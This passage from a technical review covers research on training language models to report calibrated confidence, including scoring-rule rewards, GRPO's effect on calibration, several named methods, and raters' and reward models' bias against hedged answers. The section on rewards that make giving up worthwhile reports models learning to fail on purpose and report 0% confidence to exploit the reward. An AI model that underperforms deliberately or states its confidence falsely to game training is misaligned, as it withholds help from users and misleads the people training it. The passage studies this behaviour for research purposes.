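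Lee and Lee's own method also asks the model to state its confidence in its reasoning. A right answer loses some reward if the two confidences differ, and a wrong one loses more reward the more confident the model was in its reasoning. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and lowered ECE a little further, to 0.18, 0.15 and 0.25 for the three models. But the reward is no longer proper. If both deductions have a weight of 1, for example, the model earns the most reward on average by stating 40% confidence in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lowering overconfident models' stated confidence more strongly, which would make an already calibrated model underconfident.

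Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that always stated its average accuracy would have scored 0.230, so here the training taught the model a good deal about which of its answers were wrong. The share of errors with a stated confidence above 70%, which they class as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

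### When the reward makes giving up worthwhile

Tan and colleagues tested whether models really exploit the loophole in badly designed rewards, where a model fails on purpose and reports 0% confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a range of rewards on four sets of questions and compared its accuracy afterwards. One set was a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed at random, which makes a question harder if they were needed. Here c is the stated confidence:

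| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 53.1% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Log loss only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier loss | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
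| Correctness minus the Brier loss (RLCR) | 31.2% | 51.1% | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 31.7% | 33.1% | 61.1% | 19.2% |

When trained on the Brier score or log loss alone, the model stopped answering. Training on a proper score without a bonus for correctness therefore teaches a model to fail in ways it can predict, at least when the same training also shapes its answers.

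In theory, the doubled Brier loss makes giving up worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below 50%. On the modified HotpotQA, the model lost 16% of its right answers on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, so it was mostly giving up where the theory predicts. On DeepMath it gave up entirely, sometimes writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Yet it kept trying on the hard BigMath problems, which it got right only a third of the time. The theory identifies which rewards a model can exploit, but whether the model learns to do so in a particular training run seems to depend on the questions.

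The rewards that met the conditions for safety mostly kept accuracy close to that of correctness-only training. The exception is the reward in the last row, which lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easy DeepMath questions even though it gives the model no reason to fail. It penalises overstated confidence more than understated confidence, and models trained with it tended to be less overconfident, as expected. A developer who chose it for that reason would still have to check accuracy.

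Another way to close the loophole is to train the answers first and the confidence afterwards. Wang and colleagues did this when they re-ran *Rewarding Doubt*, a method by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues that uses log loss with a capped penalty. They took a model that had finished RLVR and trained only its confidence, so it couldn't improve its score by changing its answers. ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.17 on mathematics and from 0.52 to 0.24 on general questions, with almost no change in accuracy. RLCR's ECE was slightly lower on mathematics (0.14) but higher on general questions (0.31).

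A model could also give up openly, by saying "I don't know". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training a model to do this at whatever level of risk the user chose. The prompt included a threshold t, and the model got 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. But the trained model declined about equally often whatever the threshold, and declined too often even when wrong answers carried no penalty. Wu and colleagues blame the noise that changing the threshold added to training.

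They then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards, counting the model as declining whenever its confidence fell below the threshold. Averaging the reward evenly over all thresholds gives the RLCR reward again. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Compared with correctness-only training, calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) fell from 0.56 to 0.18, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.90, and accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.5%. Training on the same verdicts had failed to teach the model when to decline, but it did teach the model to state a confidence that users can use to decide whether to rely on an answer.

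### Starting habits and other ways to report confidence

Most models state only a narrow range of confidences, which limits what reinforcement learning can teach them. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models and found that fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. They show that training's effect on each confidence level is proportional to how often the model states it, so training hardly affects "30%" if the model almost never states it.

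After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still didn't lower its confidence enough on hard problems. Wang and colleagues tested the trained model on two sets of mathematics problems and found that accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The training was still useful, raising AUROC across all their mathematics tests from 0.72 to 0.82.

CalibSFT widens the range of confidence the model states before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 responses to each question and gives each response a target confidence, halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%, which averages to 60%. The model is then fine-tuned on equal numbers of responses at each level of confidence. It learns the confidence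 from all of these responses but the reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't learn to repeat its mistakes.

Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on general questions. Four other methods, including *Rewarding Doubt*, also had better average ECE and AUROC when started from this model, and accuracy rose by one or two points on average. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning matched RLCR's ECE on mathematics, but its AUROC on general questions was 0.61, below the untrained model's 0.66. Training a model to copy target numbers seems to correct its average confidence more readily than it teaches the model to recognise its own errors in new subjects.

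Wang and colleagues also trained models to state confidence as "low", "medium" or "high" instead of as a number. With RLCR alone, words gave an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.74 on mathematics, while percentages gave 0.14 and 0.82. Three words can't separate answers as finely as a hundred numbers, but the same verdicts can train a model to use either.

Guo and colleagues trained a model to flag doubt with a single marker while it was still reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Under these rewards, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the marker appeared in 58.7% of responses with wrong answers, up from 38.0%. Accuracy also rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of that gain may have come from the model learning to finish its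 responses, since only 58.9% of them contained a final answer in the required form before training.

Fan and colleagues compute confidence from the model's probabilities instead of having it write a number. At the end of a response, the model can produce either of two reserved symbols, one for high confidence and one for low. The confidence is the probability of the first symbol divided by the combined probability of both. This is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can calculate exactly how to change them to reduce the squared error between the confidence and its target, without trying different numbers to see which score best. The target mixes the verdict on the response with the average verdict for the question.

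In one training run on mathematics, this method had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93, while RLCR averaged 0.159 and 0.83 over three runs. When Fan and colleagues tested models on mathematics after training them only on programming, this method's ECE was 0.117 and RLCR's was 0.170. Its confidence values are also more varied, so a user who wants to reject answers below a certain confidence had 372 usable cut-offs on the mathematics tests, compared with 15 for RLCR. However, a reader can't see the model's confidence unless the developer converts the hidden probability into text.

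Writing a single number discards some of a model's information about its errors. Before any training, Qwen3-8B's written confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 on mathematics. When Fan and colleagues averaged all the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, AUROC rose to 0.77. ECE barely improved, from 0.47 to 0.44, so the model was still far too confident.

### Steps, alternatives and long tasks

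A long answer can contain many claims, and one verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which of them are wrong. Wu and colleagues tried to train confidence in each step of a mathematical solution using only a verdict on the final answer, so they had to combine the step confidences into one number for the Brier score.

Multiplying the steps' confidences works for the solution as a whole but not for the individual steps. Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the solution, which is reasonable if the solution is wrong, even though 80% may be far too high for the faulty steps. If the lowest confidence is used instead, the model has to put the 11% on a particular step, ideally the one most likely to be wrong. However, the reward then doesn't depend on the other steps' confidences as long as they are higher, so it doesn't train the model to get them right.

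Wu and colleagues had GPT-5 judge each step. Before training, calibration error for steps was 0.46 and AUROC was 0.62. Training with the product changed these to 0.31 and 0.74, and training with the minimum changed them to 0.26 and 0.79. The model therefore learned something about its individual steps from one verdict per solution, but a calibration error of 0.26 is still high. Tan and colleagues describe a more direct method by Zhang and colleagues, which requires a verdict on every sentence of a long answer. Each sentence is given a confidence, which is rewarded with log loss based on whether the sentence is factually correct.

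*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several alternative answers with a confidence for each, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss, so it requires a verdict on every alternative. On a medical diagnosis test, the trained model's three answers per patient included an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate attempts by a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first answer was right less often, 43% of the time compared with 55%. That might be acceptable to a doctor listing conditions to test for, but it would not be to someone who reads only the first answer.

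AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, raise the opposite problem, because a single outcome has to be used to score dozens of statements. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a Qwen2.5-7B agent state at every step how likely it was to complete its task. Hathidara scored each of these confidences against 1 if the simulated environment reported that the agent had succeeded, and against 0 if it reported that the agent had failed.

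On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 across four versions of the training, with no clear change in the success rate of about 20%. Much of the improvement in ECE came from learning that most steps belong to failed attempts. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful ones. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always gave 5.7% as its confidence would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so some barely beat it.

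Some of the remaining error may also come from the reward. Two of the versions added a small bonus for stating a confidence away from 0% and 100%. When this bonus is added to the plain Brier score, a step with a 5.7% chance of success earns the highest expected reward at a stated confidence of about 18%. That gap of 13 points is close to the ECE of 0.115 that Hathidara measured for this version.

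The agents learned to recognise earlier which tasks were too hard. This raised AUROC over the first three steps from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of those steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The training did not clearly improve the agents' ability to tell successful attempts at the same task from failed ones, except in the first few steps of TextWorld, a set of text adventure games.

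In a separate experiment with recorded attempts at an online shopping task, Hathidara compared six rewards and found that all had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88. One of them, absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule and encourages exaggerated confidence, which AUROC doesn't measure.

### How well calibrated are frontier models?

Nearly all of these experiments used models with eight billion parameters or fewer, which are tiny by the standards of the leading developers. Wu and colleagues also prompted several large models from 2025 for their confidence on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. The last two rows are their own small model, which they had trained only on mathematics:

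| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 30.8% | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct before training | 6.2% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training | 5.8% | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Of the four large models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right most often but had the worst calibration. Its calibration error was about what it would have been if the model had stated 100% confidence in every answer. Wu and colleagues describe their small model's calibration as on a par with that of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is true for Gemini, but Grok-4's error was clearly lower. The small model's error of 0.46 suggests that its confidence averaged around 50%, though only 6% of its answers were right. Its AUROC of 0.70 is better evidence that something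 it had learned from mathematics carried over to factual questions.

Newer models can still be badly calibrated, as the ConfidenceBench scores and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra's predictions about geometry conjectures showed. Open conjectures are an extreme case because a model has few past attempts at comparable problems to learn from, and its calibration on everyday questions could be much better. These results also aren't evidence against proper scoring rules, because we can't tell from a model's answers whether its developer trained it with such a rule.

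## Averaging verdicts within a training batch

A proper scoring rule produces calibration only over many verdicts, and the training algorithm determines how they are combined. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Depending on the details, this comparison can stop a proper scoring rule from producing calibration or make its signal less noisy.

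### How GRPO scores a group

GRPO has the model answer each question several times, often eight, and gives each response a reward. It then works out how each response did relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group vary. Training makes the words of a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if negative. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

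The group average shows how hard the question is for the model, so GRPO doesn't need the second model that an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains to predict this. A proper score stays proper when the average is subtracted, but not after the division. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that in a group of eight, the subtraction shrinks the expected update by an eighth and leaves its direction unchanged.

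### Dividing by the spread can undo a proper score

Bereket and Leskovec trained models to predict yes-or-no outcomes that are partly random, using log loss as the reward. Their first test used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability of "yes", and a minimal model that could only pick a percentage from 1 to 99. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly change a given pattern of gene activity in cells. AUROC here measures how well the predictions separate "yes" outcomes from "no" outcomes:

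| Algorithm | ECE, artificial | AUROC, artificial | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial questions, the model trained with standard GRPO predicted 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below it. Accuracy was almost the same for all three algorithms, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

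This happens because all the predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome. At 90% confidence, the Brier score pushes a prediction down after a "no" nine times as hard as it pushes it up after a "yes". If the predictions in a group are all close to 90%, their rewards vary nine times as much when the outcome is "no", and dividing by the standard deviation cancels this difference. Each "yes" then pushes the prediction up as hard as each "no" pushes it down, as with absolute error, so the prediction moves toward 100% if "yes" is more common. The same cancellation happens with log loss.

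The bias shifts the predictions, and that shift makes the bias larger. If the true probability is 70% and the predictions cluster around 70%, the division makes training behave as if the true probability were about 84%. Once the predictions reach 84%, training behaves as if the true probability were 93%. If the predictions are spread evenly over the whole scale at the start, the bias is very small, but it grows as they converge.

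Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, found the same harm in a much larger model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. They trained it to search the news and forecast events, some with more than two possible outcomes. Whether the reward was the Brier score or log loss, the division made the forecasts steadily worse during training but barely changed how often the model's top choice was right. It mostly damaged calibration rather than discrimination. The forecasts became too extreme, although Ye and colleagues show that with several outcomes the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

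When a model states its confidence in an answer, unlike in these forecasts, a group can contain both right and wrong answers. Their rewards are then divided by the same standard deviation, so the division doesn't cancel the difference between them. But if the model gives the same answer all eight times, the whole group is right or wrong together, as in the gene experiment. If it answered 100 questions this way and got 70 right, training would push it towards 100% confidence. Leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues did for RLCR, avoids the problem.

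### The share of right answers as a target

A group can also supply a better estimate of the model's chances than one verdict does. If five of eight answers to a question are right, the model's accuracy on it is probably somewhere near 62.5%. Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), the method of Ma and colleagues, trains confidence towards a mixture of this share and the verdict on the answer itself:

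target = λ × share of the group that is right + (1 − λ) × own verdict

The weight λ is 0.5 in the main experiments, so the target is halfway between the two, as in CalibSFT. The confidence reward is the negative of the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target.

DCPO also trains the answer and the confidence separately. It calculates one advantage from the verdict, which affects only the reasoning and answer, and another from the confidence reward, which affects only the stated number. RLCR uses a single advantage for the whole response, so sound reasoning gets less credit if the number at the end is badly off. Ma and colleagues prove that when a model is overconfident and its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the updates that improve accuracy and calibration partly oppose each other. Separate training also removes the incentive to fail on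 purpose, because the confidence reward no longer reinforces the words that produced a bad answer.

They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with eight responses per question. These are averages over five sets of test problems:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, own verdict only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO, group share only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
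| DCPO without separate training | 57.3% | 0.258 |

Removing the separate training hurt calibration the most. Removing the group share raised ECE by only 0.01, while removing the individual verdict raised it by 0.08.

The group share gives all eight answers to a question the same target, so a model trained on it can learn only how hard each question is, not which of the answers are right. The model can still get a good AUROC on a test that mixes easy and hard questions, since right answers come mostly from the easy ones. On MATH-500, the easiest of the five sets, training on the group share alone gave the lowest ECE of the three versions, at 0.038. On the much harder AIME 2025 problems, its ECE was 0.433, compared with 0.141 for single verdicts and 0.130 for the mixture.

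### Are single verdicts enough?

Ma and colleagues argue that single verdicts are insufficient for calibration because they are noisy and drive confidence to extremes. The extremes come from using absolute error, not from the verdicts. Under the Brier score, single verdicts push confidence by the same total amount as their group average would. Suppose a model gives eight answers, each with 90% confidence, and five are right. Each right answer pushes confidence up by 0.2 and each wrong one pushes it down by 1.8, for a net push of 4.4 down. Scoring all eight against the group average of 62.5% pushes each down by 0.55, which also totals 4.4.

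Noise in single verdicts slows learning but doesn't change what the model should learn. A model that states 80% confidence may get a good or bad reward depending on whether that particular answer was right, and averaging removes some of this luck. Ma and colleagues found that the size of updates varied more from step to step with single verdicts than with the mixed target. But the group share is also noisy, typically off by about 16 percentage points with eight answers and a true accuracy of 70%.

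Tan and colleagues point out that the DCPO reward isn't proper, so it doesn't necessarily reward calibration. DCPO's theorem about optimal confidence assumes a strictly proper rule, and absolute error isn't one. Mixing in the group share reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model gets 70% of its answers to a question right and can't tell which ones. With a weight of 0.5, the target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 70% gives an average error of 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.21. Stating 85% gives 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.15, so the model does best by overstating its confidence by 15 points.

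Squaring the error fixes this, because the average target is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70. But the mixture has a second fault that squaring doesn't fix. If the model does know that an answer is right, its target is still only 85%. Here is the best confidence to state for each weight, assuming that the group share is exactly 70%:

| Weight on group share | Can't tell, absolute error | Can't tell, squared error | Knows it is right | Knows it is wrong |
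|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 70% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 92.5% | 70% | 92.5% | 17.5% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% | 85% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 77.5% | 70% | 77.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

RLCR scores confidence by squared error, with no weight on the group share. Only this rule makes an honest confidence score best in every case. The mixture's good results must therefore come from something other than a better target, such as less noise, separate training or errors that offset each other.

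Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ran a fairer comparison of the targets. They used squared error throughout, left out the division and trained the answer and the confidence together in every case. They tested a 7-billion and a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics:

| Target for confidence | ECE, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 7B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own verdict (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.029 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
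| Group share | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Half of each | 0.059 | 0.027 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Group share before answering, verdict after | 0.028 | 0.022 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Averaging helped the smaller model. For the larger model, though, single verdicts did about as well as the mixture and better than the group share. This is consistent with averaging making learning easier without being necessary for it.

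The last row is CALIBER itself, which has the model state its confidence twice. The first time is before it starts reasoning, when it has only the question to go on, so the right target is its success rate on that question. The second is after it has answered, when it can also assess its own reasoning, so the right target is the verdict on that answer. The table shows the second confidence. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 30B model's ECE rose from 0.022 to 0.087, while the 7B model's ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024. On each of three sets of unfamiliar questions, however, both models had a lower ECE with the original targets. For the 30B model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, ECE was 0.025 with the original targets and 0.143 with the swapped ones.

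Training the first confidence was awkward because GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group of responses to the same question. Those responses share the same success rate, so if the model also states similar confidence in each, their confidence rewards barely differ. The much larger reward differences between right and wrong answers then outweigh these small ones. Finlay and colleagues therefore had to train the first confidence alone for 100 to 400 steps before adding the other rewards.

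### Rewarding right answers for agreeing

A group of answers also shows how consistent the model is. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses this in CSR, a method that derives confidence from agreement between answers instead of having the model state it. During training, a right answer gets the usual reward of 1 plus a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that agree with it. A wrong answer gets only a bonus, equal to the share of the other answers that disagree with it.

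For example, four of eight responses might correctly date the Treaty of Tordesillas to 1494, while three give 1493 and one gives 1506. Each "1494" agrees with three of the other seven answers and gets a bonus of 0.43. Each "1493" disagrees with five and gets 0.71, and the "1506" disagrees with all seven and gets 1. The bonus teaches the model to repeat its right answers and vary its wrong ones, so that agreement becomes a sign that an answer is right.

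After training, the developer samples several answers to a question and computes a confidence from how they are distributed. It is 100% if all the answers agree, 50% if they split evenly between two alternatives and 25% if they split evenly between four. The Tordesillas answers would give 38%. Every answer to a question gets the same confidence, so, like the group share, it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

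Yu and colleagues trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on four sets of questions. Average ECE was between 0.11 and 0.13 for CSR and between 0.16 and 0.20 for RLCR. AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.87 for CSR and about 0.70 for RLCR. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RLCR, because its confidence is based on a single response and CSR's is based on 16 sampled answers. CSR isn't a proper scoring rule, so its confidence isn't guaranteed to match accuracy on a new set of questions.

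The bonus can't replace the reward for being right. When Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model on the bonus alone, its accuracy fell to about 3%, because a model that is usually wrong can earn a high bonus by giving a different wrong answer each time. The combined reward has the same weakness on hard questions. By the end of training, the bonus has a weight of 1.2, so if only one of eight answers is right, that answer earns 1, while a wrong answer that no other response repeats earns 1.2. This may be one reason why CSR raised the Llama model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 19% to only 27%, while training on correctness alone raised it to 31%.

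GRPO can also cancel a reward for agreement. If a group contains just two answers and they agree, both get the same bonus, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) describes this cancellation and shows that dividing by the standard deviation adds another distortion in larger groups. When the reward favored varied answers, the division shifted the balance of answers that training settled on by up to 0.19.

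Agreement between answers can also replace verdicts. In *TTCL* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the target for confidence in an answer is the share of the group that gave the same answer. They applied this to a Qwen3-8B model that had learned calibration on mathematics with RLCR but was badly overconfident on factual questions. ECE on those questions fell from 0.73 to 0.29 without anyone marking an answer right or wrong. However, a model can be consistently wrong. If six of eight answers make the same mistake, the target for that mistake is 75%. Because the method also rewards the most common answer, training can end with all eight responses giving one wrong answer at nearly 100% confidence. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the targets from earlier rounds of training, so that they change slowly.

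### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Calibration-aware policy optimization (CAPO) distinguishes between right and wrong answers to the same question, which the group share doesn't do. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) compare each right answer to a question with each wrong one and train the model to be more confident in the right one. They measure confidence by the average log probability that the model gives to the words of its response, so the model doesn't state a number.

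Ordinary GRPO gives every right answer in a group the same advantage, however confident the model was in it. It therefore spends as much effort on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on pairs that it ranks the wrong way round. CAPO weights each pair by

1 / (1 + exp((confidence in right answer − confidence in wrong answer) / τ))

where τ is 0.5 for the larger of their two models. If the right answer is ahead by 0.5, the pair has a weight of 0.27. If it is behind by 0.5, the weight is 0.73, so the model learns more from its confident mistakes. This is the same S-shaped curve that developers use to fit a reward model to preference data, but here a checker's verdict decides which answer should win, not a rater's taste.

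CAPO also skips right answers to which the original model assigned a very low probability, since these may be lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it assigned a very high probability, since these may be mostly sound reasoning with a small slip. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell during training.

On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter model was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one to the same problem 54% of the time after GRPO and 79% of the time after CAPO. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the figures were 63% and 78%. CAPO's accuracy was similar to GRPO's or better. GRPO had worsened the ranking of right answers above wrong ones by confidence during training even without the division by the standard deviation, so removing the division doesn't fully fix overconfidence when the reward depends only on correctness.

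CAPO improves discrimination but not calibration, because adding the same amount to the confidence of every answer would change none of its comparisons.

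## How raters respond to confident and hedged wording

Most of the training described so far relied on an automatic checker. No such checker exists for many of the questions people ask chatbots, so developers depend on raters, who rarely find out afterwards which answers were right. A rater who can't easily check the facts still notices whether an answer opens with "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure".

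### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues measured the effect in a second experiment. They gave five models hidden instructions that changed the tone of their writing. One asked for an authoritative, persuasive response, another asked for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more varied how complex the language was. A baseline had no instruction about tone. The models produced 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. As in the first experiment, separate groups of crowdworkers rated quality and marked errors, and this time a third group rated how assertive each output was. The researchers then checked 300 outputs for errors themselves.

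The table gives the share of outputs with each kind of error, leaving out refusals. An inconsistency is a misstatement of something in the request, such as a summary that changes a detail of the article:

| Instruction | Factual errors, raters | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistencies, raters | Inconsistencies, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
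| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

The raters ranked the three versions in the wrong order for accuracy. They rated assertive text the most accurate, but the researchers found twice as many factual errors in it as in cautious text. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' percentages are rough because the 300 outputs were split among five instructions, with about 60 for each, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

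The raters had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably didn't do much of this. They earned 60 pence per pair of outputs, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which implies that a typical rater spent under three minutes checking two outputs for seven kinds of error.

More assertive outputs also got better ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Hosking and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether raters find assertive answers better or find good answers more assertive. There are two other reasons not to treat 0.68 as the effect of tone alone. First, the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a persuasive response is usually a good one. Second, the instructions changed the content of responses as well as their tone,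 so raters could have been reacting to both. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in a cautious tone, one model replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin.

### Hedged answers lose slightly more comparisons

Preference data shows more directly what raters choose. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four datasets used to train an open reward model for hedges and emphatic phrases. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Since each comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose texts with hedges about 47% of the time.

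Emphatic phrases did hardly any better. They appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones, so a text with such a phrase won about 48% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues compared the types directly, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones, and hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but have no similar preference for certainty. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* suggests a reason emphasis doesn't help. People find "I am certain" less credible than "It is certain", perhaps because "I am certain" reminds them that the speaker could be wrong.

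The small effect of hedges may reflect differences in accuracy rather than a dislike of hedging. Zhou and colleagues had earlier prompted nine models to answer multiple-choice questions and express some level of confidence. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, and emphatic ones 53%. If the texts in the preference datasets followed the same pattern, raters who cared only about accuracy would also have rejected hedged texts more often. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the choices counted may not have been made by humans.

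*Feedback Forensics* found no consistent dislike either. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how far human choices favour particular traits, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Here it is 1 if raters always choose the answer with more of a trait, −1 if they always choose the other one, and about 0 if the trait makes no difference:

| Trait | MultiPref | PRISM | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
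| Acknowledges limitations or uncertainty more | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Refuses to answer | 0.18 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

MultiPref and PRISM are research datasets, and the arena votes come from users who compare two models' answers online. If the answers appear in random order, −0.18 means that arena users chose the more uncertain answer about 41% of the time, while 0.06 means that MultiPref's raters chose it about 53% of the time. The datasets rank in the same order in both rows, so uncertainty does worst where refusals do worst. Three datasets are weak evidence, but an answer that admits a limitation often also declines to help, so some of the apparent dislike of uncertainty may be a dislike of getting no answer.

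*PRISM-X* (2026) sorts people's stated preferences about AI into groups, one of which is a preference for reliable answers and clear admissions of uncertainty. Someone may sincerely want this in general and still choose the more confident of two answers when they can't tell which is right.

### The reward model's dislike is much stronger

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model that developers had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions such as "What is the capital of Mauritania?" with only the opening words of a response, such as "I think it's". They used 30 common openings and 183 question-and-response pairs in all. They compared the scores with the choices of 25 people who saw similar openings and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up:

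| Opening | Average reward | Share of people relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's ...") | 4.03 | 86% |
| Emphatic ("I'm certain it's ...") | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's ...") | −1.86 | 10% |

People treated plain and emphatic openings almost alike, but the reward model's scores for them differed by more than three points. People rarely relied on answers with hedged openings, which is appropriate because the purpose of a hedge is to make readers check the answer. A reward model that gives hedges low scores trains the chatbot to leave them out.

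The reward model's scores are far from what the raters' choices imply. Under the formula that links scores to choices, a text that wins 47% of its comparisons should score only about 0.1 points below its rivals. The reward model scores plain openings 5.9 points above hedged ones, a gap about 50 times as large, which implies that the plain opening would win 99.7% of the time.

The comparison is imperfect because the raters and the reward model judged different amounts of text. In the datasets, a hedge might be two words in a paragraph, and raters could judge the rest of the paragraph too. In the probe, the reward model scored only the opening, and an opening with a hedge and no answer resembles a refusal. Raters might also have been harsher if they had compared only openings. Still, a developer can't assume that a slight tendency in the ratings will remain slight in the reward model. Leng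 and colleagues have since tested how confidence stated as a number affects reward model scores.

### Do people dislike uncertainty, or "I'm not sure"?

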